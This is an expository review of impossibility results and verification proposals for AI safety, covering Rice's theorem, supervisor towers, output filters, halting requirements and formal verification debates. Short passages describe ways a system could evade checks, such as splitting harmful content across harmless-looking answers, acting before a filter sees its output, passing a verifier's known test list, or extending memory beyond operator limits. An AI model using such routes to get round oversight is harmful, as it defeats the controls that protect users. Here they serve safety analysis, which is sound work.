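Gumbau Mezquita addresses this problem of successors. For a system that does not change, he relies on Rice's theorem and Trakhtenbrot's theorem. In 1950, Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary statement of first-order logic (the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists") is true in every finite structure.

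Gumbau Mezquita treats a finite structure as a hardware configuration and concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all configurations. He uses this to argue against Melo and colleagues, who propose building only machines that halt. He grants that an algorithm can check any single configuration, although the check may take too long to be practical. An operator who knows the hardware needs to check only that configuration, but Gumbau Mezquita replies that a self-modifying system might move to a different one.

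His main new theorem, Theorem 7, is about change over time. Let P be a safety property, and let Φ be a computable rule that turns the code of any program into the code of its next version. He requires that if two programs compute the same function, their next versions do too. PRESERVE is the set of programs whose status stays the same at the next step, so that both versions have P or neither does. The theorem states that PRESERVE is undecidable under these conditions:

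- a program that computes the nowhere-defined function lacks P, and so does its next version;
- at least one program has P and loses it at the next step.

Membership in PRESERVE is a semantic property because it depends only on the function a program computes. It is also non-trivial because, by the conditions above, some programs belong and others do not. Rice's theorem therefore applies. Gumbau Mezquita describes the result as Rice's theorem "applied one level up".

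He then draws a stronger conclusion, that even if a program is known to be safe now, no algorithm can determine whether its next version will be. Theorem 7 does not imply this, as his own example shows. In that example, P is "halts on every input", and the next version of a program keeps its answer to input 0 but runs forever on every other input, so no next version has P. If a program is known to have P now, it follows without further computation that its next version will not. PRESERVE is undecidable here only because no algorithm can decide which programs have P now.

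Other rules do support his conclusion. Suppose a program is safe if it answers "ok" to input 0, and its next version answers input 0 the way the current version answers input 1. A safe program then stays safe only if it answers "ok" to input 1, and no algorithm can decide that for every safe program. But this question is about the current program, and its undecidability already follows from the usual reduction from the halting problem.

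Self-modification therefore adds no new kind of undecidability. Because Φ is computable, anyone can compute the next version and examine it like any other program. But verification takes more work, because a proof that one version is safe does not cover the next unless someone has also proved that Φ preserves safety.

For some rules of self-modification, people can prove that every version of a system will be safe. If every version has to pass its output through the same filter, one proof about the filter would cover them all, even if the system went on changing forever. Gumbau Mezquita claims that only a system whose computed function has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, but the filter is a counterexample unless the conditions of Theorem 7 hold. Those conditions require a rule that makes at least one safe program unsafe. He accepts that restricting the permitted changes can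 avoid the theorem, but says the system would lose some capacity for self-improvement.

### Towers of supervisors

If no simple checker can certify a general AI system, a second AI system might supervise it, and a third might supervise the second. Gumbau Mezquita states in Theorem 8 that no finite tower of supervisors gives a certified guarantee that the system at the bottom will stay safe. Each supervisor's reliability is in doubt for the same reason as that of the system below it, and the one at the top has no supervisor. He applies this to scalable oversight, a family of methods by which people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones.

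The theorem assumes that every supervisor modifies itself, using a rule that can make a safe program unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor must be Turing-complete to judge a Turing-complete system, but this gives no reason why it should also rewrite itself. The tower could end in a short, fixed program that only checks proofs, which engineers could verify once. This program would refuse any change that the AI system submitted without a proof. Gumbau Mezquita discusses such a scheme, called "proof-carrying code", and objects that it would block safe actions whose proofs are too long.

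His Theorem 9 concerns verifiers that examine a system's behaviour on a finite list of inputs at each stage. For any such verifier that approves a system when all the results are good, he constructs a system that behaves well on the listed inputs and badly on all others. At every stage, the verifier approves a version that is unsafe. The construction uses the list, so the system's designer must know in advance which inputs the verifier will try, and a single test outside the list would expose the fault.

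Gumbau Mezquita extends this result to every verifier that finishes in finite time, arguing that no algorithm can inspect infinitely many inputs. This argument fails for verifiers that read code, such as the analyser that tracks ranges of numbers. He also accepts that whether a particular system ever becomes unsafe unnoticed is an empirical question that no general theorem can settle.

### Systems that may abstain

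Alfonseca and colleagues require a yes or no answer for every program. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) study AI systems that may also answer "don't know". They call a system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, and trusted if its users assume that it is accurate. A system has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving each case for which a person has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can have all three properties.

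For an AI system A that judges whether programs halt on every input, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program G that A can never approve. G takes as input a program P and a supposed record, T, of every step A takes when judging P.

1. G checks that T is a genuine record and that it ends with the verdict "halts on every input". If not, G stops.
2. Otherwise G runs P on the pair (P, T) and returns an output different from P's.

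If A is accurate, G halts on every input, because it runs P only when A has correctly found that P always halts. If A approved G, then G, given its own code and the record of that approval, would have to return an output different from its own output. This is impossible, so A never approves G. People who trust A can use this reasoning to conclude that G always halts, so they can solve a case that A cannot.

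The construction resembles the earlier proof that every sound verifier fails to clear some safe program. Because G examines a record instead of running A, the result also covers systems that make random choices or might never finish. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for a system that judges whether programs enter "harmful" states, provided that the system always halts and does not enter such states itself. They call entering a harmful state a semantic property, although two programs that compute the same function can pass through different states. Their proof by self-reference does not require the property to depend only on the function a program computes.

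When A checks programs for safety, it will fail to approve some harmless ones, as any sound verifier does. Retraining A to recognise G would not remove the limit, because the retrained system would fail on a new version of G that refers to that system.

Two further results in the paper extend the limit to weaker demands. One concerns whether a program halts within a fixed number of steps, N, so unlike the halting theorem it does not depend on infinite running time. For any N, there is a program with a short proof that it runs for more than N steps, but an accurate system cannot report this without running for almost N steps itself. When N is large enough, the system will in practice never answer.

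The other result allows some error. If the system answers "halts" with probability p, the program's chance of halting only has to be within 0.25 of p. For any system that meets this standard and always finishes, some program provably halts with probability at least 0.99, but the system always abstains on it.

Panigrahy and Sharan stress that these limits are worst cases, and that a system subject to them could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Every program they construct refers to the system that must judge it. They suggest, more speculatively, that such references may not be implausible once systems have general-purpose abilities. An AI system that writes code could in principle produce such a program if it had information about which checker would examine the code. An accurate checker would abstain, however, and the operators could then refuse to run the program.

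## Arbitrary programs, designed programs and trained ones

The most common objection to arguments from Rice's theorem is that engineers only need to establish facts about the program they build, not about every possible program. The theorem rules out a procedure that works for all programs, but it allows proofs about particular ones.

If we ignore the difference between arbitrary programs and designed ones, the argument against safe AI applies equally to pocket calculators. "Adds two numbers correctly" is a non-trivial semantic property, so no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has this property. For example, suppose a program takes two whole numbers a and b, runs some other program p for a steps, and returns a + b if p is still running and a + b + 1 if p has halted. It adds correctly only if p never halts, and nobody may know whether p does. But a calculator's designer needs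 only one program that adds correctly, and she can write it so that she knows the reason for every step.

Developers who want proofs about software usually write the design, the code and the proof together, and avoid constructions that would make the proof hard. The objection is therefore strongest for systems that people design in detail. A developer who first trains a large, opaque system and only then asks whether it is safe loses much of this advantage.

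Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, makes the same distinction. He writes that the task is, fortunately, not to take a highly intelligent machine and work out how to control it. He says a machine that people can only view as a black box "might as well have arrived from outer space", and he puts the chances of controlling a superintelligent one at roughly zero. He makes a similar argument about methods that guarantee people will not understand the result, such as copying a human brain electronically or evolving programs by simulated natural selection.

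### The Cambridge reply

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge raised the objection in February 2021, after popular accounts had presented the paper by Alfonseca and colleagues as a refutation of safe AI. CSER compared the problem to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict, and researchers have proved that an operating system correctly implements its specification.

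CSER adds that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. This is true of the programs in impossibility proofs, which mathematicians construct to defeat a checker. But a program can be hard to predict without that effort. A program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture needs only a few lines of code, and nobody knows whether it halts.

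Alfonseca and colleagues tried to block the objection by assuming that a superintelligence might run any program as a subroutine. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. Such an AI could still surpass people at the tasks they face, because those tasks are not arbitrary. A person with pencil, paper and eraser could in principle carry out any program step by step, but people have reasons for the procedures they follow, and nobody calls them "unpredictable in principle" just because they have this ability.

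This answer is weaker for an AI system that runs code supplied by strangers. Even then, a designer can sometimes prove a limit that holds whatever the code does. A web browser, for example, runs scripts from every site its user visits. If the browser gives scripts no way to read the user's files, no script can read them, and nobody has to predict what each script will compute. Real browsers have had flaws in such barriers, but these are mistakes in particular programs, which engineers can find and repair. A larger difficulty is that a barrier stops only the effects its designer thought of. A script that can display text may still show a message that tricks the user into giving away a password.

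CSER warns that complex programs can have unintended consequences and calls this a great potential source of risk. It does not claim that AI systems will be easy to predict in practice.

### Yampolskiy's 91 percent

Yampolskiy accepts the objection in theory. He agrees that researchers could design a particular AI with the safety properties they want, but thinks they will probably have to deal with an AI that somebody else built without safety in mind.

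His evidence is attendance at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. As of 2020, the main event could draw more than 10,000 people, while a safety workshop there might draw up to 100. He infers that safety-minded researchers have about a 1% chance of creating an early artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broad, roughly human abilities. He then generously supposes they are ten times as productive as their colleagues, which raises their chance to about 9% and leaves about 91% for "an arbitrary AI".

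The arithmetic is right. If safety-minded researchers make up a share s of the field and each does k times as much work as anyone else, their share of all the work is ks / (ks + 1 − s). For s = 0.01 and k = 10, this is 0.1 / 1.09, or about 9.2%, and everyone else does the other 90.8%.

The result depends heavily on s, however. If 10% of researchers were safety-minded, the same formula would give them about 53%. Workshop attendance is a rough measure of who cares about safety, and attendance in 2020 is weak evidence of who builds the most capable systems in later years. The calculation also treats AGI as the work of one researcher, drawn at random in proportion to output. But large teams build the leading systems, and a team can include some people who think about safety without all of them doing so.

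Even if the 91% were correct, it would not show that Rice's theorem applies to the resulting system. In the theorem, "arbitrary" means that the verifier must give the right answer for any program it receives. It does not describe a kind of program. The letter-counting program discussed earlier outputs only digits, and anyone can prove this even if its author never thought about safety. An author who cared about safety might still write a program that nobody can verify.

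Yampolskiy could instead mean that an inspector must be ready for whatever AI the field produces, which he describes as drawn from the space of general intelligences that are easiest to generate. But that space contains only some possible programs, and Rice's theorem does not settle whether safety is decidable within it. If every candidate were a neural network of a known type and size, with inputs of limited length, there would be finitely many cases and the question would be decidable, although checking them might take far too long. If the candidates included a program of the form "run p, then do harm" for every program p, the question would be undecidable. The inspector cannot tell which of these situations holds from the fact that the developers ignored safety.

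The inspector's situation is most like the one in Rice's theorem when a hostile supplier knows how the checker works, because the supplier can then write a program to defeat it. Yampolskiy mentions malicious software as one area where researchers have applied the theorem. But antivirus programs catch much malware without classifying every program correctly, and a stricter inspector could refuse any program that comes without a proof.

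Despite these criticisms, Yampolskiy's practical concern is still valid, because a system is much harder for others to verify when its developers leave no explanation of how it works. But this is a claim about engineering, and the 91% is only an estimate of how likely such neglect is, not of how likely the system is to be unsafe or beyond control.

### Systems built from proved parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose avoiding the inspector's problem by building AI systems that are aligned from the start. Their paper, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, appeared in *Scientific Reports* and is the journal version of their 2024 preprint.

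They first prove that the inspector's problem has no general solution. They call a model aligned if the judge J accepts its output on every input. They require J to reject at least one input-output pair, because otherwise every model that always answers would be aligned. They also require J to accept at least one output for every input, because otherwise no model could be aligned.

Their argument follows the self-referential proof of Rice's theorem but replaces the property "never outputs X" with J's approval. A model runs the supposed verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verifier reports.

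They also give a reduction from the halting problem and acknowledge that their formal proof could simply restate Rice's theorem. One of their examples does not fit the theorem, though. They list "does this neural network ever reach a certain internal state?" as a semantic property, but the answer depends on how the network computes its output.

They propose starting with a finite set of models that engineers have proved to be aligned and operations they have proved to preserve alignment. Any model built from these models by applying the operations finitely many times is then also aligned. They call the starting models and operations "axioms" because the description of how to build a model also serves as a proof that it is aligned.

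A simpler example is the property of always giving outputs between 0 and 1. If two functions have this property, so do their average, their product, and 1 minus either one. An engineer can combine these operations in infinitely many ways without having to check that the finished function stays in this range.

Alignment is harder to preserve. Suppose one aligned model summarises a patient's question and another gives advice based on the summary. The judge accepts the summary as a response to the question and the advice as a response to the summary, but might still reject the advice as a response to the question if the summary left out an allergy. Connecting two aligned models therefore does not always produce an aligned one, so engineers would need to find operations that preserve alignment. Melo and colleagues do not provide a set of such operations for large language models, the systems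 behind chatbots, but say they intend to apply the method to these models.

### The output filter

Melo and colleagues also describe a way to make an existing model aligned without examining its code. The system runs J on each output of the model M and releases the output if J accepts it. Otherwise, the system releases a substitute that J accepts, such as a refusal to answer.

The system is provably aligned with J because every output it releases is either one that J has accepted or a substitute that J accepts. This holds for every model M that always halts, including one that nobody understands.

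The same short proof covers every machine that runs the filter correctly, so the filter is not affected by Gumbau Mezquita's objection to Melo and colleagues that checking a finite, halting machine certifies only one hardware configuration. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out an algorithm that decides all statements about finite structures, but it does not rule out proving a particular one. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that no verifier for AGI can be sound, complete and fast enough to use. The filter avoids this "trilemma" because it does not determine whether M is aligned.

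But the guarantee is only as good as the judge. Melo and colleagues accept that the main practical difficulty is defining J in the first place, which is the problem of outer alignment. The filter also presupposes several other things:

- J must always halt, and do so quickly enough to run on every output.
- J must be able to recognise a bad output from the input and the output alone. Whether a chemical recipe does harm also depends on who reads it and what they do next.
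- Everything the model does must pass through the filter. A model that can send messages while it is still computing could do harm before J sees its final answer.
- The harm must show up in a single output. A model might give a thief ten harmless-looking answers that together explain how to open a safe.

If the output is itself a program, J faces the problem Rice's theorem is about. J could still reject every program it cannot prove safe, but it would also reject some useful ones.

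Developers already use similar filters. Melo and colleagues compare their proposal with Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block a language model's harmful outputs. These classifiers learn from examples what to block, so they may fail on inputs unlike those in their training data. The one-line proof still applies to a system with such a filter, but it shows only that the classifier accepts every output the system releases, not that those outputs are harmless.

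The same construction can also produce a provably misaligned system. Anyone can take a model that always halts and replace its outputs with ones that J rejects. Melo and colleagues note that the resulting system might not be very useful to an attacker, because the substituted outputs carry little information.

### The halting requirement

Melo and colleagues want AI systems to be guaranteed to halt, since the filter cannot check an output that is never produced. Many neural networks meet this requirement for a single calculation, because they perform additions, multiplications and a few other simple operations in a fixed number of layers.

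This certainty can disappear when a program repeats a step. A language model writes text piece by piece until it produces an end marker, which it might never do, so operators set a maximum length. An AI agent is a program that calls the model again and again, using the results of one step to choose the next. Even if every call ends, the agent may continue forever. Some developers deliberately make models reason for longer. The s1 model, for example, runs with a technique that suppresses the marker for the end of its reasoning and adds the word "Wait" instead, because longer reasoning improves its answers.

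The simplest remedy is a counter that stops the whole system after a set number of steps. Melo and colleagues also suggest a hidden parameter inside the model that eventually forces it into a final state it cannot leave, whatever the input. They would limit the number of final states to about 32 (2⁵) so that human specialists could examine each one.

They claim that ensuring a system halts makes its alignment decidable, but this is true only if the system also has finitely many possible inputs. With infinitely many, no verifier can tell, for every program that always halts, whether it will ever output X. This is because such a program can run another program for n steps on input n, and output X only if that program has halted by then. The paper's examples avoid this difficulty because their inputs have a fixed length of L bits, so a computer could in principle run the network and the judge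 on all 2ᴸ possible inputs. Similarly, if a deterministic agent stops after T steps and receives L bits of information at each step, there are at most 2ᴸᵀ sequences of observations to check, though checking them all could take impractically long.

Melo and colleagues also propose giving an AI system a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes, that eventually favors stopping. The function has the form U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that rises with running time t until it exceeds every possible reward. They illustrate the idea with the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. A broom with this utility function would eventually lose more by continuing than it could gain.

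This would guarantee halting only if the system acted to maximise U. The inner alignment problem is whether a trained system pursues the goal its designers specified, and the proposal is supposed to help solve that problem. A counter that the system cannot alter is a better guarantee, since it halts the system whatever its goal.

Stopping also does not make a system safe, because it may do harm before it stops. The journal paper's title, in which halting machines "resolve" undecidability, makes a stronger claim than the title of Melo and colleagues' preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. But Melo and colleagues state in both versions that decidability "is not a solution for the alignment problem". Decidability only makes it possible, in principle, to check whether a system is aligned.

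### Trained neural networks

A trained neural network is neither an arbitrary program nor one designed together with a proof. Developers choose its layout, including the number of layers and the operations in each. A training algorithm then adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one part of the network affects another, until the network does well on examples. Nobody chooses the individual weights or knows in advance what each will contribute.

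Rice's theorem does not prevent proofs about individual programs, so it does not by itself make proofs about trained networks impossible. Some people argue that it does. They describe a network as an uninterpreted pile of numbers, misstate the theorem as preventing anyone from proving anything non-trivial about an arbitrary program, and conclude that developers cannot train an AI first and prove it safe afterwards.

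A more careful version of the argument starts from the fact that developers cannot know in advance which network training will produce. They need a method they can apply to any network it might produce, so the problem seems to involve many programs again. But the method does not have to classify every network correctly. It can reject any network it fails to prove safe, and it only has to handle networks with the chosen layout. The practical question is whether it would ever accept a network good enough to use.

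For simple properties, such methods exist. The range analysis described earlier for ordinary programs also works on neural networks. Suppose training has produced a tiny network that takes a number x and computes

y = 3 · max(0, 2x − 1) − max(0, 1 − x),

where max(0, z) means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the network sounds an alarm whenever y is positive, and that engineers want to be sure it does so for every x from 0.8 to 1.

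1. For these values of x, 2x − 1 lies between 0.6 and 1, so the first term of the formula lies between 1.8 and 3.
2. 1 − x lies between 0 and 0.2, so the network subtracts at most 0.2.
3. y is therefore at least 1.6, and the alarm always sounds.

This proof covers infinitely many inputs and does not require knowing why training produced the numbers 3, 2 and 1. The method can fail on other networks because it ignores how quantities are related. For example, a network that computes max(0, x) − max(0, x) always outputs 0, but for x between 0 and 1, the ranges alone show only that the output lies between −1 and 1. In larger networks, this imprecision can build up from one layer to the next.

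Engineers can also establish some properties before training begins. Melo and colleagues give the example of a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. Its raw output might be any number, but a final function converts that number into one between 0 and 1. The result is therefore always a possible probability, whatever weights the network learns, though the estimate may still be wrong.

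The properties that researchers have verified in trained networks are mostly of this limited kind. They include local robustness and bounds on how quickly a network's output can change as its input changes, according to Delegation Risk Framework's *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, an unsigned overview and so only a rough guide. A network is locally robust at a given input if small changes to that input do not change its answer. For example, a proof might show that no slight alteration to one photograph of a stop sign can change how a network classifies it. The proof would not cover other photographs or show that the network classified the original correctly.

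The overview gives a limit of about a million neurons, the network's basic computing units, and only in specialised cases. It also warns that verified components may behave unexpectedly when combined. Chip designers deal with a similar problem by proving that small parts of a chip, such as the circuit that divides numbers, are correct and running randomised tests on the whole chip.

Network size is one obstacle to verification, and another is the need to define exactly what is to be proved. To prove that a network will still recognize a stop sign when the picture is altered, engineers can specify which changes they mean and which answer they want. Nobody has an equally exact definition of "never helps anyone do serious harm", so even a verifier that could handle a network of any size would have no exact property to check.

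### The dispute over formally verified AI

In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable AGI. Melo and colleagues present their work as support for this view. *Guaranteed Safe AI*, a related programme from a 2024 position paper, combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks an AI system against both. Critics of these proposals mostly doubt that anyone can describe the world accurately enough, and they seldom rely on Rice's theorem.

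Dickson (2024) points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that formal proofs start from completely specified rules and symbols. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of such rules. Even if they did, engineers would still need accurate data about the starting conditions before they could prove what an AI system would do in the real world.

Omohundro replied that people do have a complete formal account of the physics of everyday life, in the Standard Model of particle physics together with Einstein's theory of gravity. Each branch of engineering also has its own models and rules for safe design, and researchers are translating some of them into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. He dismissed the halting problem for the usual reason, that engineers design their systems to be verifiable. He expected AI to make proofs much easier to produce,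 and cited experts who thought that by 2026 AI systems would prove theorems as well as people with doctorates.

Other participants questioned whether knowing the basic laws helps. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and often rely on measurements because they cannot derive the results from particle physics. A defender of Omohundro's position responded that physicists know what each approximation leaves out and can calculate more exactly when they need to. A proof based on an approximation is still only as reliable as the approximation.

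One critic, who favours formal proofs for ordinary software, gave an example that involves no physics. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. It is much harder to prove that the program will never send a series of normal-looking requests that triggers an unknown fault in a database elsewhere on the internet. That would require a description of every other system the program might affect, including undiscovered faults, whereas the proof about the motors concerns only the program itself.

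The problem is worse in biology. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving a biological design harmless would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists do not yet know what much of the RNA in the human body does. He supports using AI to write verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. He also says that developers offering only verified tools could not compete with those offering generally capable AI.

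When another participant asked whether he hoped to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, Omohundro said his aim was narrower. He wants to protect the infrastructure that AI systems might attack, including software, cryptography and the chips on which AI runs. An untrusted AI could propose a design with a proof that it meets a stated requirement, and a simple, trusted program would check the proof, so people would not have to verify the AI itself. This is consistent with Rice's theorem, because the checker can reject any design whose proof is missing or faulty. The critic answered that this would be a partial solution at best, since a hostile AI could secretly build its own infrastructure.

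Dickson wrote that most supporters expect proofs to guarantee a 0% failure rate for complex AI in the physical world. Martinez Suñe replied that this misdescribes *Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose specifications can include probabilities of harm. A proof might then show that the chance of an accident is below some limit, as long as the model of the world is accurate.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the programme, names Dickson's post and Hatfield-Dodds's talk as the most substantive criticisms. In the discussion that followed, a critic asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, meaning a description certain to include every way a person might react to what an AI tells them. A description that broad would probably include harmful reactions to almost any message, so a verifier that relied on it would approve almost nothing.

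A critic in the same discussion called it "risible" to claim that useful descriptions of this kind are feasible. He supported monitoring AI systems while they run, but argued that monitoring would be pointless if developers had a guarantee. This last point is mistaken if the guarantee depends on a model of the world. The proof does not show that the model is accurate, so developers would still have to watch for events the model excludes.

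One supporter wrongly claimed that Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a formal proof of every safety property a system has. The theorem guarantees proofs only for statements that follow from a given set of first-order axioms, and those axioms may not settle every question about a program that can run forever. As the discussion of Rice's theorem showed, if a formal system proves only true statements and a computer can check its proofs, there is at least one safe program that it cannot prove safe.

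Less than a year after the 2024 position paper, one defender of *Guaranteed Safe AI* agreed that it had produced no compelling demonstrations, but said researchers had not promised any so soon. He added that several planned to wait for AI tools that were better at writing code and translating informal ideas into formal ones. Such tools could make it much easier to prove that a system meets its specification, but people would still have to decide whether the specification rules out the harm they want to prevent.

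## Whether real AI systems meet the conditions of Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem is about the set of all programs, with no limit on memory. Fox argues that an intelligent machine is a physical device and can therefore compute only what some Turing machine can, because quantum computers can simulate any quantum system and Turing machines can simulate quantum computers, though perhaps very slowly. This makes AI systems no more powerful than Turing machines, but the same is true of a pocket calculator, and people can find out what a calculator does. Applying the theorem requires something closer to the reverse, that the systems people want to check include programs for every computable function.

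### Finite memory

Every real computer has finite memory, and one with n bits can be in at most 2ⁿ states. If it receives no further input and nothing happens by chance, each state determines the next. A computer that is still running after 2ⁿ steps must have been in some state twice, so it will loop forever. Halting is therefore decidable for such a machine, because one can run it for 2ⁿ steps and check whether it has stopped.

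Nobody could carry out this procedure. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 1.4 × 10¹¹ bits, so its number of possible states has about 41 billion digits. Even a small neural network has too many possible inputs to check. A network that reads handwritten digits from pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, each either black or white, has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible inputs, or about 10²³⁶. Checking a billion billion of them a second would take more than 10²¹⁰ years.

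Finite memory therefore puts real computers outside Rice's theorem, but doesn't by itself provide a usable verifier. There are better ways to verify a property than trying every case. A proof like the earlier one, which showed that the cat-recognising network's output always lies between 0 and 1, would cover all 10²³⁶ pictures at once.

Gumbau Mezquita uses chess to show that a finite problem can still be intractable. He puts the number of positions at about 10⁴⁴. A computer could in principle find the best move in each by working backwards from the final positions, but in practice it would never finish. He adds that finding an efficient supervising algorithm for chess is equivalent to settling whether P = PSPACE, that is, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem it can solve with a modest amount of memory. This is a mistake, because P and PSPACE concern how the time and memory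 needed grow as the board gets larger. They do not determine whether there is a fast method for the ordinary 8 by 8 board. For the same reason, a theorem about how verification time or memory grows with system size cannot by itself show that a particular AI system is too hard to verify.

### Single passes, capped replies and open loops

Most large language models are transformers, which are neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different positions. For a given model, the number of operations in one pass through its layers depends only on the length of the text, so a pass always halts.

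A single pass is also much weaker than a Turing machine. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) collects the known limits. If a transformer stores every number with the same fixed precision and rounds after each operation, one pass can compute only what circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can compute with AND, OR and NOT gates. Such circuits cannot determine, for inputs of every length, whether the number of 1s is odd. If the precision grows slowly with the length of the input, and attention averages equally over the highest-scoring positions, the same kind of circuit can reproduce the pass if it also has gates that take majority votes. This result does not cover the more common softmax attention, which takes a weighted average over all positions.

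Generating a reply with a maximum length also halts, because it takes a limited number of passes. The number of possible inputs is finite too. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window (the amount of text it can read at once) of 100,000 tokens can receive about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ different texts. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) accepts that deployed language models with fixed context windows and finite precision are not Turing-complete in the strict sense that Rice's theorem requires.

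The situation changes when a program calls the model repeatedly and saves its notes in files. Such a loop can imitate a Turing machine:

1. The files hold the tape, with one symbol on each line, and a record of the current state and line number.
2. The program shows the model the current state and the symbol on the current line.
3. The model finds the matching rule in a table in its instructions. It replies with a new symbol, a new state and a direction.
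4. The program updates the files and calls the model again, unless the new state is a halting state.

Each call is short and always ends, but the loop can run any Turing machine whose table fits in the instructions, as long as the model makes no mistakes and the disk has room. This includes a universal Turing machine, whose table can be quite small. An agent with a tool for running code does not need the loop, because it can run the program on an ordinary computer.

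An agent that runs whatever program its user supplies also has the property that Alfonseca and colleagues do not assume: it is a single fixed system that runs any program given as input. If its storage were unlimited, no algorithm could determine, for every task, whether the agent would ever output X.

Operators can make the system finite again by limiting its steps and storage, but the limits must cover the whole job. If an operator restarts the agent after every time-out and gives it back its files, the separate runs together form one run with no limit. The agent can also extend its memory beyond the operator's disk by leaving notes on a website and reading them later.

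No real agent has unlimited storage, so Rice's theorem applies to agents only as an idealisation. It is still informative, because a verification method that depends on the agent eventually running out of storage would be useless to an operator.

### NP-hardness

For finite systems, the obstacle is the amount of computation that verification requires. Computer scientists call an algorithm fast if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast algorithm can solve, and NP is the class for which a fast algorithm can check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP itself. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm, an assumption known as P ≠ NP, but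 nobody has proved it.

The best-known NP-complete problem is satisfiability: given a list of logical conditions, can every condition be true at once? A small neural network can encode this problem. Take the condition "a or b or not c", and write 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression

1 − max(0, c − a − b)

equals 0 if c is true and both a and b are false, and 1 in every other case. It is therefore 1 exactly when the condition holds. For a list of m conditions, a network can compute one such expression for each, add them up and subtract m − 1. Its output is 1 if all the conditions hold and 0 or less otherwise. A fast method for determining whether such networks ever give a positive output would therefore be a fast method for satisfiability.

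This example restricts the inputs to 0 and 1. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verification is also NP-complete for ReLU networks, which take ordinary numbers as inputs and are built from the function max(0, z). Strictly, the NP-complete question is whether a bad input exists. Anyone can confirm a bad input by running the network on it, but if none exists, there may be no short proof of that. The search for a program's violations has the same asymmetry.

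NP-hardness, unlike undecidability, allows an algorithm that always gives the right answer, though it may be too slow to be useful. NP-hardness also concerns the worst case, and problems that arise in practice are often much easier, so engineers routinely solve satisfiability problems with very many variables. Großmann, who doubts that anyone can solve alignment in general, notes that worst-case results do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify.

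### The two barriers in *No Certificate for Alignment*

Agarwal's paper, which first appeared in March 2026, combines NP-hardness, Rice's theorem and a limit on testing. Agarwal argues that a verifier that must answer "aligned" or "unaligned" for every system cannot be sound, complete and tractable (fast) all at once. "Sound" and "complete" have the same meanings here as they did earlier for program analysis.

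The "semantic barrier" is that a sound and complete verifier cannot be tractable. This follows from Katz and colleagues' result for ReLU networks, if P ≠ NP, and from Rice's theorem for Turing-complete systems. Agarwal accepts that deployed language models are not Turing-complete, so the part of the argument that applies to them does not use Rice's theorem.

The "statistical barrier" is that a sound and tractable verifier cannot be complete. It rests on the assumption that, for any finite list of test inputs, an aligned system and an unaligned one can give the same answers. A tractable verifier has time for only finitely many tests, so it must give some such pair the same verdict. If it is sound, it rejects both, including the aligned one.

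Agarwal illustrates this with a classifier that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and answers 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The classifier counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A classifier with θ = 0.04 and another with θ = 0.06 give different answers only for inputs between those two values, so tests on other inputs cannot distinguish them.

But the proof assumes that a verifier can learn about a system only by testing it, whereas under Agarwal's own definition the verifier is given the system itself. In the example, a verifier can read θ and compare it with 0.05, which is sound, complete and fast. Even a tester who cannot see θ could run the single test x = 0.05, which gives the right verdict for every θ except 0.05. Agarwal also proves that n tests must miss a range of aligned classifiers at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide, but in that proof he chooses the standard for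 alignment after the tests are fixed.

The statistical barrier therefore limits testing from outside, such as by a customer or regulator who sees only a model's replies. Developers can read the weights, although for a large network this doesn't reveal the answer as directly as reading θ does. They are limited by the computation needed to analyse the weights, which is the semantic barrier, so the two barriers are less independent than Agarwal claims. If P equals NP, a verifier that reads the weights could be sound, complete and fast for the problems that Katz and colleagues studied.

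Agarwal points out that any two of the three properties are achievable together:

- Without tractability, exact solvers such as Reluplex and Marabou can verify networks of moderate size.
- Without completeness, refined forms of range analysis can quickly verify a network on a limited region of inputs. It may then be harder to make sure that inputs in use stay within that region than to do the verification.
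- Without soundness, tests can at best limit the probability of approving a misaligned system. Agarwal puts all current alignment evaluations in this group, including red-teaming, in which people try to provoke failures.

Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region, then applied range analysis to ten boxes of increasing size inside the square. The analysis proved that the output was at least 0.5 in boxes covering up to 49% of the square, but it was inconclusive for the largest boxes. For the whole square, it guaranteed only an output of at least 0.0002.

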